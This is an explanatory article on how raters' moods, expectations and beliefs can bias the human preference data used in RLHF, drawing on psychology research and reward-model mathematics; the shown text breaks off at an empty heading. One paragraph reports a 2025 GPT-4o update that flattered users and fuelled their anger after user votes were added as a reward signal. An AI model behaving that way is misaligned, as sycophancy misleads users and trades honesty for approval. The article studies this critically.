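# How raters' mood, expectations and prior beliefs affect human preference data

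## What a preference label is and what it is supposed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. People read a model's answers and record which they think is better. Developers use those records to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, and then use its scores to train the model that the public talks to. The method suits tasks that have no single correct answer and no known formula for quality, such as writing a poem or finding the right tone.

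A preference label records a rater's judgment that one answer is better than another, or the score or thumbs up or down that a rater gave a single answer. Developers treat it as a measurement of the answers. But the rater may be tired or cheerful, may have a guess about which company's model wrote which answer, and will usually have opinions about the subject. Some of this may affect the label and, in turn, the model trained on it.

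### One pair, from prompt to trained model

Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, gives an example from February 2025, when the models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A, in neat rhymed couplets, describes a fish who finds her small round bowl full of wonders. Poem B rhymes loosely and plays on the saying that goldfish have a three-second memory, so each lap of the bowl feels new. Neither poem is a wrong answer to the request. Suppose a rater reads both and picks B.

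In real training, both answers usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models differ in their writing habits, and that labels on a related model's answers are more dependable for training. The training set contains the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem, but not the rater's reasons.

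*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard account of what happens next. This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the resulting model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model was a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

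The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d be the score of poem B minus the score of poem A. The chance that a rater prefers B is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. When the poems have equal scores, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Turned round, the formula reads d = ln(P / (1 − P)). This quantity is the log-odds, the scale on which reward scores differ, so a 73% preference and log-odds of 1 are the same thing. Only the difference matters, as Lambert points out: adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

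Each label carries a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Before training, the model might score the two poems alike, so d is 0 and the penalty for this rater's choice of B is 0.69. The penalty would fall to 0.31 if d were 1 and rise to 1.31 if d were −1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over all the labels as small as possible. The rater's choice therefore slightly raises the scores of poem B and of other answers that resemble it, perhaps in their loose rhyme or humour.

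In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 in the InstructGPT work), and the reward model scores them without any human judgment. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model. A modest amount of human data can have a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Any quirk the raters shared would have influenced the model just as strongly.

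### Label formats

The goldfish label is a pairwise choice. In many interfaces, raters also mark how strong their preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or, in some early work at Anthropic, an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers generally reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

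A numerical rating is a score for a single answer, say 4 out of 5. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching a prompt's highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, though according to Lambert the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. In a pairwise choice, the rater judges both answers in the same frame of mind. If a developer pairs an answer rated 4 on Tuesday with one rated 3 on Friday, the difference in scores also reflects any change in the rater between those days.

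A thumbs up or down is the least informative format, giving one bit about one answer, usually from an ordinary user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added such votes as a reward signal in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company judged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update included several other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the votes contributed. It still illustrates how a label meant to record whether an answer was good can partly record whether it pleased the user.

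### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who had done well on a screening test. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI now uses hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers.

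Anthropic draws on data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who have agreed to share their data, according to its Claude 4 documentation, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A later Anthropic document, which ConductAtlas reproduces in part, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers on outside platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms over eleven months. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so the 133 million exchanges are not a count of preference labels.

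Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes better-paid labelers as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time workers who label in their off hours. Someone who rates answers after a day at another job may well be tired, but this description of the workforce provides no evidence about the labels it produces.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a rater's state of mind affected a preference label, because datasets include so little information about raters. For each InstructGPT answer, OpenAI's contractors recorded overall quality, invented facts, violent content and other attributes of the answer. PRISM, a public dataset of rated conversations from 2024, also includes raters' demographic details, which *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) calls rare in public preference data. But a rater's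 age and country don't show their state of mind when they chose a label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more widely used datasets also lack repeated items and information about timing. Without these, nobody can compare a rater's labels from different times of day or check whether the rater would make the same choice twice.

Commercial data is mostly unavailable. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the question as open.

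### Mood, expectation and belief

An incidental mood is a feeling that is present during a judgment but that the thing being judged did not cause. For example, the rater comparing the two goldfish poems may have just argued with a landlord and find any cheerful verse irritating. If poem B makes the same rater laugh, the poem caused that feeling, and it is a large part of what the label should capture. Mood, fatigue and stress are all part of the rater state, which is the rater's temporary condition while labelling.

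An expectancy effect is a change in someone's judgment of a thing caused by what they were led to expect of it. For example, a rater who sees the words "new model" above poem B on the labelling page could read its loose rhymes as daring, when they might otherwise have looked careless.

A prior belief is one the rater held before judging, either about the subject of an answer or about the system that wrote it. A rater who thinks it cruel to keep fish in bowls may dislike poem A for portraying a captive fish as happy. Another who is convinced that Claude writes better poetry than ChatGPT may guess which poem is Claude's and favor it. This second kind of belief overlaps with expectation, since a belief about a system creates an expectation about its answers. The practical difference is that a developer can prevent expectations created by the words "new model" by removing them from the page,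 but can't remove an opinion the rater already has.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose that 60% of all suitable raters would choose poem B under ideal conditions. If a developer asks 100 of them, the share who choose B will typically differ from 60% by about 5 percentage points, because of who happened to be in the sample, who misread a line and who was having an off day. With 10,000 raters, the typical difference is about half a percentage point. This difference is called random error, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

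Suppose every rater sees the heading "new model" above B, and this raises B's share from 60% to 65%. This shift is a systematic bias. The results will center on 65% whether the developer collects 100 labels or 10,000, so collecting more only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The Bradley-Terry score difference rises from 0.41 to 0.62, and the developer can't tell from the labels that the extra 0.21 came from the heading.

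Random error makes preferences look weaker than they are, even in large datasets. If a fifth of the labels are coin tosses, a true preference of 73% is measured as 68%, and the fitted score difference falls from 1 to about 0.78. The better poem still scores higher, whereas a systematic bias could reverse the order.

Moods can produce random or systematic error. When raters' moods vary for unrelated reasons, the effects tend to cancel out in a large enough pool. But any effect of a stressful deadline shared by a whole team will not cancel out. The number of labels can also be misleading, because many labels can come from one rater in one sitting. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, and a single ranking could produce up to 36 of them.

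Raters can agree because they share a bias, so high agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that their labels measure what they should. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training, so most of what the reward models learned was common to the group. But the contractors had the same employer and the same instructions, and two raters who have both read "new model" above poem B will agree more often because of it.

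The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random error but has no term for bias. It can be derived by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's score plus random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. Stanford's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on learning from preferences, cautions that this assumption about human cognition may not hold. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) supports the approach by proving how fast reward models based on the formula converge. However, these models converge towards the scores that best account for the labels people gave, including any bias those people shared.

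### Which influences count as contamination

An influence on a label is a bias only if it moves the label away from the right answer, and what counts as right depends on what the developer wants to learn. The guide for OpenAI's Project Lily, as Cox quotes it, asks for answers that grasp the user's intent, are helpful and accurate, and read as clear, natural and suitably warm. A rater who follows it is applying the company's standard on behalf of a user they don't know, and should not let a personal dislike of rhyme affect the label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with nearly the opposite purpose. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries talked to a model about their values, and their instructions included the words "we rely on your genuine opinions". That dataset is meant to record the rater's own settled views, such as a view about keeping fish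 in bowls.

A rater's bad mood one morning contaminates the label under both sets of instructions, because it has nothing to do with the poems, will probably be gone tomorrow, and is not shared by the people who later use the model. One could reply that everyone judges in some mood, and that a person's preference is the average of their judgments across good and bad mornings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept something close to this. They hold that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. The reply works if raters' moods while labelling are a fair sample of people's moods while reading the answers, but not if raters late in a long shift are worn down in a way that most users are not.

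Lasting beliefs are harder to classify. A rater who has always believed the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory may mark down a correct answer about how long they remember things. That belief is as durable as a moral conviction, but a developer who wants accurate answers has to count its effect as error. A rater's labels can also pass every repeat test without measuring what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that many labels do not reflect stable preferences at all, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer had emotional support in mind.

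A rater's expectations can be reasonable. If a rater cannot check a medical claim, knowing that it came from a reliable source is evidence that it is true. But the reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the answer, not the source shown to the rater or the rater's opinions and mood. Training can therefore only treat the effects of these as random variation or attribute them to something in the text.

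## How a mood or an expectation could change a comparison

A rater in a bad mood may think less of every answer. But in a pairwise choice, the label records only which answer the rater preferred, so the mood changes the label only if it lowers the rater's opinion of one answer more than the other. Psychologists have several theories of how feelings and expectations affect judgments, but they developed most of them for judgments of one thing at a time, such as a product, a stranger or one's own life. We mostly have to infer what these theories predict for a pair of chatbot answers.

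A rater might have to choose between two sensible replies to a user who writes late at night that they have lost their job and don't know how to tell their partner. The warm reply opens with "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening", says that losing a job doesn't make anyone worth less, and ends by suggesting a sentence to start the conversation. The plain reply is a list of steps: pick a quiet moment, give the news in the first sentence, and know how much the household has saved and the deadline for claiming unemployment benefit.

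### Feelings used as information

In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) revisit their twenty-year-old theory that people often evaluate something by asking themselves "How do I feel about this?" instead of reviewing it in detail. This shortcut works well when the thing itself caused the feeling. But Schwarz (2010) explains in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that people notice what they feel more readily than why, and tend to treat any feeling as a reaction to whatever they are attending to. A mood with an unrelated cause then produces mood-congruent judgment, in which people judge things more favourably in a good mood and less favourably in a bad one.

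The theory also predicts that a mood loses its influence once the person traces it to an unrelated cause. In one well-known test, rainy weather lowered people's reported satisfaction with their lives, but not when the interviewer had first asked about the weather. People mistake the cause of a mood more easily than the cause of an emotion such as anger, which is about something in particular. A rater who has just argued with a landlord knows the cause of the anger and may set it aside. An hour later only a vague irritability remains, and Schwarz and Clore suspect that this is when anger is most likely to influence unrelated judgments. A rater who notices the bad mood can also overcorrect and judge too generously. According to Schwarz, this happens mainly when people have little else to base the judgment on.

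The theory predicts that a cheerful rater will like both replies more and a gloomy rater will like both less. But the direction can depend on the question. Schwarz and Clore discuss people judging how well a sad story made them sad. Someone in a good mood is likely to rate the story lower because they don't feel sad. Similarly, a cheerful rater whose instructions ask for suitable gravity might rate both replies to the unemployed user lower. Either way, the mood shifts both ratings in the same direction.

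### Mood and memory

The psychologist Bower proposed in 1981 that each emotion is a unit in a memory network, linked to events the person experienced along with it. A sad mood activates the unit for sadness, which makes sad memories and ideas come to mind more easily. Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as Information*, describes how this would affect the way people understand new information. They interpret it through whichever fitting concept comes to mind most easily, so a mood can change what they take an ambiguous statement to mean.

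A cheerful rater may read "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening" as kindness, while a gloomy one may read it as a stock phrase. The deadline for claiming benefit means the same to both. Mood should therefore affect ratings of the warm reply more than ratings of the plain one, because more of the warm reply is open to interpretation. That would be a differential shift, a change in judgment that favours one answer in a pair over the other. When raters use their feelings as information, the result is instead a common shift, which raises or lowers the ratings of both answers equally.

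Schwarz describes other differences between the two accounts. If mood affects judgment through memory, pointing out the cause of a mood shouldn't remove its effect, and a mood should matter more when its cause is related to the subject. A rater who also lost a job last month would then be more affected by this pair than a rater who is equally low because of a football result. If people instead use the feeling as evidence, its cause should matter only when it makes the feeling seem irrelevant to the judgment.

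Schwarz argues that the experiments favour the explanation that people use their feelings as information, and that the effects of mood on memory are fragile. *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, for instance, reports that people remembered about as many words from a list learned in the opposite mood as from one learned in the same mood. But that experiment tested the recall of word lists, and the part of Bower's theory that is relevant to raters is about how people interpret ambiguous sentences.

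### When thinking harder lets more mood in

The affect infusion model, which Forgas summarises in the textbook chapter *Affect and Thought*, makes room for both accounts. How much a mood influences a judgment depends on how the person goes about it, and Forgas distinguishes four ways:

- In direct access, the person repeats a verdict they already hold. A rater who has seen a hundred nearly identical refusals may do this, and mood should have no effect.
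- In motivated processing, a definite goal controls what the person looks for. A rater who ticks off a list of required items should also be largely immune to mood.
- In heuristic processing, the person takes a shortcut, and the shortcut may be the mood itself. This is the case that Schwarz and Clore describe.
- In substantive processing, the person thinks hard about something unfamiliar and draws on many memories and associations, some of which the mood has brought to mind.

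Substantive processing leads to the surprising prediction that mood can influence a judgment more when people think harder about it. Forgas reports, for example, that mood changed people's impressions of an unusual character, such as a medical student who was also a hippy, more than their impressions of a typical one. The replies to the unemployed user are hard to rank, and raters have no checklist that determines which is better. If the prediction is right, mood should influence close comparisons like this one more than pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong, and telling raters to think harder would not stop mood from affecting the label.

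Forgas and Schwarz disagree about which route is more common. Forgas holds that people use their feelings as a shortcut mainly in casual judgments, when they have little at stake and little time or information. That could describe a contractor who rates replies to a stranger's message under time pressure, but it fits poorly for a specialist who spends an hour on one comparison.

### Mood and care

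A mood can also change how carefully a rater reads. In experiments, sad people examined the details of an argument, while happy people relied more on general knowledge. Schwarz and Clore had expected people in an unexplained bad mood to think less carefully about other things, because they would be busy explaining it. In the revised theory, people take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong and needs attention, and a good mood as a sign that they can safely rely on habit. Forgas favours a version by the psychologists Bless and Fiedler, in which happy people make just as much effort but draw more on what they already know.

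A mildly sad rater should therefore be more likely to check the benefit deadline in the plain reply, and a happy one to go by its overall tone. Pham's *Emotion and Rationality* reviews research linking good moods to more intransitive preferences, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, and sad moods to fewer. Anger and disgust, however, seem to make people think less deeply, and chronic depression interferes with effortful thought. Anxious people sometimes choose without considering every option, so an anxious rater might pick the warm reply before reaching the end of the plain one.

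### What expectations do

Good moods also make people rely more on their expectations, according to Schwarz and Clore. Forgas describes an experiment in which people read a short philosophical essay attributed to either a middle-aged male academic or a young, unconventional-looking woman. A good mood increased the supposed author's influence on readers' judgments, and a bad mood eliminated it.

Psychologists call it assimilation when an expectation moves a judgment towards what was expected, as the words "new model" might for the goldfish poem. Similarly, the heading "trained with counsellors" above the warm reply could make its reassurance look like professional skill. The heading brings a concept to mind and the rater interprets the reply through it, much as a mood could change the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Assimilation should therefore be strongest where quality is hard to judge,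 and weak for something like a sum that is plainly wrong.

Contrast is a change in the opposite direction. The rater treats the expectation as a standard, and an answer that falls short of it looks worse than it would have without the heading. Someone who expects expert counselling and finds three commonplace sentences may rate them lower than the same sentences from an unnamed model. Contrast is more likely when the gap between the heading and the answer is obvious. A rater who suspects that the heading is making the answer look better than it is can also overcorrect and rate it too low.

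Expectations can also lead a rater to search mainly for evidence that would confirm them. Suppose each reply has four minor faults, and a close reading reveals two of them while a quick reading reveals one. A rater who distrusts the plain reply reads it closely and skims the warm one, so the rater finds more faults in the plain reply and the suspicion seems justified. Every fault the rater found is real, so even a written explanation of the choice would look sound to a supervisor.

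A flattering heading can raise raters' opinion of an answer, but it can also lower it if the answer seems poor by contrast with what the heading led them to expect. So a developer who knows what raters expected still can't be sure which way the expectation shifted their labels.

### What cancels in a comparison

A little algebra separates the influences that survive a comparison from those that don't. Write the value that a rater gives an answer at the moment of judging as

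V(answer) = u(answer) + a + b·f(answer)

Here u is the value the rater would give the answer in an ordinary state of mind, and a is the common shift, which is the same for every answer. The quantity f measures how much the answer has of some feature, such as warmth or length, and b is how much the rater's state changes the weight of that feature. In the ordinary state, a and b are both zero. For the warm reply W and the plain reply P, subtraction gives

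V(W) − V(P) = u(W) − u(P) + b·[f(W) − f(P)]

The common shift cancels out, so the rater's state affects the comparison only through the differential shift, which is b multiplied by the difference in warmth. This shift is zero if the rater's state does not change the weight of warmth or if the two replies are equally warm. With several features, the last term becomes a sum in which each feature has its own b.

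As an illustration, let u be 2.0 for the warm reply and 1.6 for the plain one, on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, and let their warmth be 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rater's state | Value of warm reply | Value of plain reply | Difference | Chance of choosing warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (a = 0, b = 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Bad mood (a = −0.7, b = 0) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 60% |
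| Bad mood, comfort grates (a = −0.7, b = −0.5) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| Bad mood, comfort is welcome (a = −0.7, b = 0.5) | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 69% |

A bad mood that lowers a rater's opinion of both replies equally has no effect on the choice. If the mood also makes comforting language irritating, the rater becomes equally likely to choose either reply. In a rater who wants kindness, the same mood would instead increase the warm reply's lead.

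None of the theories predicts whether b is positive or negative for warmth. If raters use their feelings as information, that produces only a. Bower's account implies a nonzero b for features that are open to interpretation, and a change in how carefully raters judge implies a nonzero b for features they can see at a glance, such as length. Qiu and Yeung (2008) mention in *Mood and Comparative Judgment* that feelings may change how people weigh the attributes of the options they compare, but their experiments did not test this.

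### What the subtraction leaves in

A rating of a single answer includes the whole common shift, because there is no second rating to subtract. Suppose a rater gives a thumbs up to any reply worth more than 1.5. The rater would approve both replies in the example in an ordinary state but neither in the bad mood, even though their preference between the two is the same. Pairs that a developer assembles from ratings made on different days have the same weakness.

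Lack of care multiplies the difference between two answers by a fraction instead of adding to it. If a tired rater takes in only half of the difference, 0.4 becomes 0.2 and the chance of choosing the warm reply falls from 60% to 55%. This can't reverse a preference, but it moves the odds of every choice closer to even. A strong mood might have the same effect even on a careful rater. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which people averaged their impressions of a thing instead of adding them up. If a mood makes up a quarter of such an average, the feelings that the replies evoke make up only three-quarters, and a difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.3.

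The cancellation also requires *a* to be the same for both answers. If a rater evaluates the warm reply, gets a rude message from a supervisor and then evaluates the plain reply, the drop in mood counts against only the plain reply. The first answer can also change the rater's mood. If the warm reply moves the rater, that feeling rightly counts in its favour, but it may last into the evaluation of the plain reply, where it is an incidental mood.

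Even a steady mood may not affect both answers equally. Qiu and Yeung argued that a mood should have no effect on choice if it shifts the evaluation of every option by the same amount. They put students in Singapore in a good or bad mood and showed them photographs of two desserts of the same flavour, one after the other. Among the happy students, 69.0% chose the dessert they saw first, compared with 38.5% of the unhappy ones. Drawing on the theory of feelings as information, Qiu and Yeung explain that people mistake their mood for a reaction to the first option they evaluate, and because they have already attributed it to that option, they discount it when they evaluate the next.

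People don't always start by evaluating the option they saw first. When three desserts differed in flavour as well as appearance, the students seemed to wait until they had seen them all and then start with the most recent. Happy students were now more likely to choose the last dessert (48%, against 26% of unhappy students). Raters who read two answers before judging either might do the same, in which case a good mood would favour the answer they read last.

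The gap between happy and unhappy students in the two-dessert experiment is about 1.3 on the log-odds scale. That is large, but only 55 students took part, and Qiu and Yeung call their effects across the whole set of experiments "quite modest". They also chose photographs with hardly any text to encourage quick overall judgments, so raters who compare long answers point by point may behave differently. If the labelling page shows answers in random order, this kind of effect helps each answer about equally often and adds only random error. It becomes a systematic bias if the newer model's answer always comes first.

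An expectation about one answer survives the subtraction in full. Let e be the effect of the heading above the warm reply. The difference is now

V(W) − V(P) = u(W) − u(P) + e + b·[f(W) − f(P)]

and nothing on the plain reply's side offsets e. If assimilation makes e equal to 0.4, the warm reply's lead doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and if contrast makes it −0.4, the lead disappears. An expectation about both answers, such as one that comes from the notice "both replies are from an experimental model", cancels to the extent that it changes both equally. Blinding, which here means taking the heading away, removes e. If the rater still guesses from the warmth which system wrote the reply, the expectation works through a feature of the text, just as a mood does through b.

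Mood can therefore change a pairwise label under fewer conditions than expectation can. An expectation often concerns one answer from the start, but a mood concerns neither in particular, so something else has to make it count unequally, such as a difference in warmth or the order in which the rater evaluates the answers. This conclusion comes from a simple additive formula, not from evidence about real labels, and it doesn't imply that the effects of mood are small, since a large b can outweigh a weak e. If people in good moods do rely more on their expectations, mood can also change the label through the heading, because e will be larger for a cheerful rater than for a gloomy one.

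## Experiments on mood and judgment

Psychologists usually test the effects of mood by putting people in a good or bad mood and asking them to rate something unrelated, most often their satisfaction with their own lives. Early experiments reported very large effects, but researchers who repeated them with many more participants found small effects or none. Only a few experiments have asked people in different moods to judge texts or choose between two things, which is closer to what raters of AI answers do.

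### The 1983 experiments

The finding about rainy weather and life satisfaction comes from the second of two experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. The first took place at the University of Illinois, in a small, dark, soundproofed room designed for hearing experiments on monkeys. The experimenters told 61 undergraduates that the study was about memory for sounds and played them short series of piano notes to memorise. They then asked the students to help develop a questionnaire during the 25-minute wait before the recognition test. Each student described a happy or sad event from their own life in great detail, which was meant to put them in the matching mood. The students then answered "preliminary" questions, including how satisfied they were with their lives.

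To give some students another explanation for their mood, the experimenters told them that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room. They told others that earlier participants had felt elated there, and told the rest nothing. If people judge their lives by how they feel, sad students who blame the room should discount their sadness and report more satisfaction than sad students who were told nothing. Those who believe the room makes people elated should report less, because they feel low in spite of it. But if a sad mood works by bringing sad memories to mind, blaming the room should make little difference, since the students have just described such a memory at length. Schwarz and Clore deliberately chose a way of creating moods that favoured the memory explanation, which they doubted.

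Schwarz and Clore's predictions held only for the sad students. The researchers suggested that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so a low mood needs more explanation than a happy one.

In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people from the student directory, either on the first two sunny days of spring, after a long grey spell, or several days into a new period of cloud and rain. They pretended to be calling from out of town so that they could ask one group, as an aside, what the weather was like. They told a second group that the study was about how weather affects mood, and didn't mention the weather to a third. In the third group, people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. In the other two groups the difference disappeared, because people called on rainy days no longer reported lower satisfaction.

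None of the interviewers noticed that asking about the weather made a difference, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced that result. But they did think it obvious that people are happier on sunny days, and they had the same weather as the people they called, so their expectations or moods could have influenced the main difference between sunny and rainy days.

Both experiments were small. Each had six combinations of mood and explanation, with about 10 students per combination in the first experiment and 14 in the second. The difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. With 14 people in each group and the usual spread of answers, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the true difference could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 points.

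### Repeating the experiments with more people

The psychologist Richard Lucas, who took part in several of the later attempts to repeat this work, reports in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (2018) that earlier experiments on mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per group. Their effect sizes (d) typically ranged from 1 to 2.5, meaning that the two groups' average ratings differed by 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. A randomly chosen person from the happy group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the sad group 76% of the time at a d of 1, and 96% of the time at a d of 2.5.

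Lucas gives reasons to doubt effects this large. In a mood experiment, the procedure changes people's mood, and their mood then changes their judgment. Suppose that describing a sad event lowers mood by one standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. The procedure should then lower life satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of one standard deviation would mean that people judged their lives almost entirely by their current mood. Yet the reported effects on life satisfaction were at least as large as the effects that such procedures usually have on mood itself.

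Small samples can explain such numbers. With 11 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Journals rarely published non-significant results, so a small true effect would mostly have appeared in print when chance had exaggerated it. Lucas adds that researchers analysed very similar experiments in different ways and emphasised different results, which makes a chance finding easier to mistake for a real one.

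Yap and colleagues (2017), a team that included Lucas, ran nine new tests with between 118 and 401 participants each. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were considerably smaller than the original ones. Lucas puts the combined estimate at a d of about 0.15, less than a tenth of the earlier average. With an effect that small, a random person from the happy group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

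Everyday moods also seem to have little effect on reported life satisfaction. Eid and Diener (2004) measured the same people's moods and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months. Life satisfaction stayed fairly stable even though moods varied considerably, and its temporary changes were only weakly related to changes in mood.

Judgments can still be unreliable for reasons other than mood. In another study that Lucas describes, people rated their life satisfaction at the start and end of an interview lasting about an hour, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But both ratings matched the same people's answers from earlier years equally well, and the questions in between had no major effect. The inconsistency looks like random error, with little sign that the interview pushed answers in one direction.

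Some context effects do appear in large samples. The economist Angus Deaton found in Gallup survey data that people reported moderately lower life satisfaction when the interviewer asked them about politics first. A single question that turned their attention back to their own lives removed the effect. Nobody has established whether the political questions worked by lowering people's moods, but the result suggests that one item in a series can affect the answer to the next.

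The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out on his blog Replication Index that experimenters create situations in which people may rely on their mood. A successful experiment therefore shows that people can rely on mood, but doesn't show how often they do so when nobody has made it prominent.

### The dispute over weather

Researchers who study weather can use much larger samples, because they can match the dates of existing surveys with weather records. Feddersen and colleagues did this with about 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey and found that weather had roughly zero effect on life satisfaction. Lucas and Lawless (2013) used data from nearly a million Americans and found no evidence that the day's weather systematically changed their answers.

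These studies differ from the 1983 experiment in ways that could explain the conflicting results. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) considers three of these differences and argues that none is sufficient.

Schwarz and Clore chose days when the weather should have had an unusually strong effect on mood, whereas the Australian survey covered the whole year. Simonsohn replies that the 1983 difference came from low satisfaction on the rainy days, which followed several similar days, rather than from unusual happiness on the first days of spring. Lucas and Lawless also checked days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or that differed from the days before, and found no larger effects.

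Second, the Australians had answered many other questions before rating their lives, so they might already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also been awake for hours before the phone call, with plenty of chances to judge their friends and classes. This reply is less convincing because, as Simonsohn concedes, mood could influence a judgment, lose its influence for a while and regain it later in the day. A string of survey questions might therefore remove an effect that would survive a morning of ordinary conversation.

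Third, the Australian answers varied less than the students', with a standard deviation of 1.52 points compared with about 1.69, although a varied national sample might be expected to give noisier data. The Australian survey also followed the same people over time, so Feddersen and colleagues could remove lasting differences between individuals.

Simonsohn also compares the 1983 effect with the effects of major life events. The difference between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed is about 1.5 points on the same scale, less than the 1.7-point difference between sunny and rainy days in Illinois.

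Schwarz objected in an email to Simonsohn that the 1983 experiment was about mistaking the cause of a mood, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the later studies didn't measure mood. Schwarz and Clore declined to comment in Simonsohn's post, but they published a reply, *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N* (2016), where N is the number of participants. They discuss, among other issues, how closely weather is related to mood and how intense the mood is.

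The objection has some force, because rain could fail to change life satisfaction either because mood doesn't affect the judgment or because rain doesn't affect mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, describes repeated attempts to find a relationship between the weather and the moods that people reported on the blogging site LiveJournal. People felt cold more often when it was cold outside, but temperature, rain and humidity seemed to have little effect on mood. Simonsohn accepts that the weather studies do not disprove the theory of mood as information. But if rain barely changes people's moods, it is harder to believe that it lowered life satisfaction by 1.7 points through mood. The tests by Yap and colleagues are better evidence about the theory because they concerned mood itself.

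Some large studies did find an effect of weather on reported well-being. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, by Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, reports a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, with larger effects on women and people in poor health. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* describes another large study in which people reported greater well-being on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview did not predict their answers, though it might have if the season or the place were the real cause. With samples this large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. These results are compatible with a small effect of weather, but do not support one as large as the effect of marriage or widowhood.

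The original result is still influential. For example, the 2025 review *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites it as showing that people are happier on sunny days, and also cites German survey data linking sunshine to life satisfaction.

### What happens when people know the cause

The attribution finding, that asking people about the weather removes the effect of a rainy day on their judgments, is hard to assess because the main effect of mood is in doubt. If happy and sad people's judgments usually differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, researchers would need thousands of participants to detect whether a reminder of the weather had halved the difference, far more than the experiments of the 1980s had.

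A reminder may also fail for some people. Västfjäll and colleagues cite research by Gasper and Clore in which chronically anxious people relied on their mood even after the experimenters had made its true cause obvious. People who usually pay little attention to their feelings did too. The reminder seemed to draw this second group's attention to a mood they might otherwise have ignored.

Västfjäll and colleagues describe research in which people who knew the cause of their feelings relied on them less when making judgments, but recordings of their facial muscles suggested that the feelings were just as strong. A rater who traces a bad mood to a missed train may therefore judge answers more fairly while still feeling just as bad.

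### Judgments about other things
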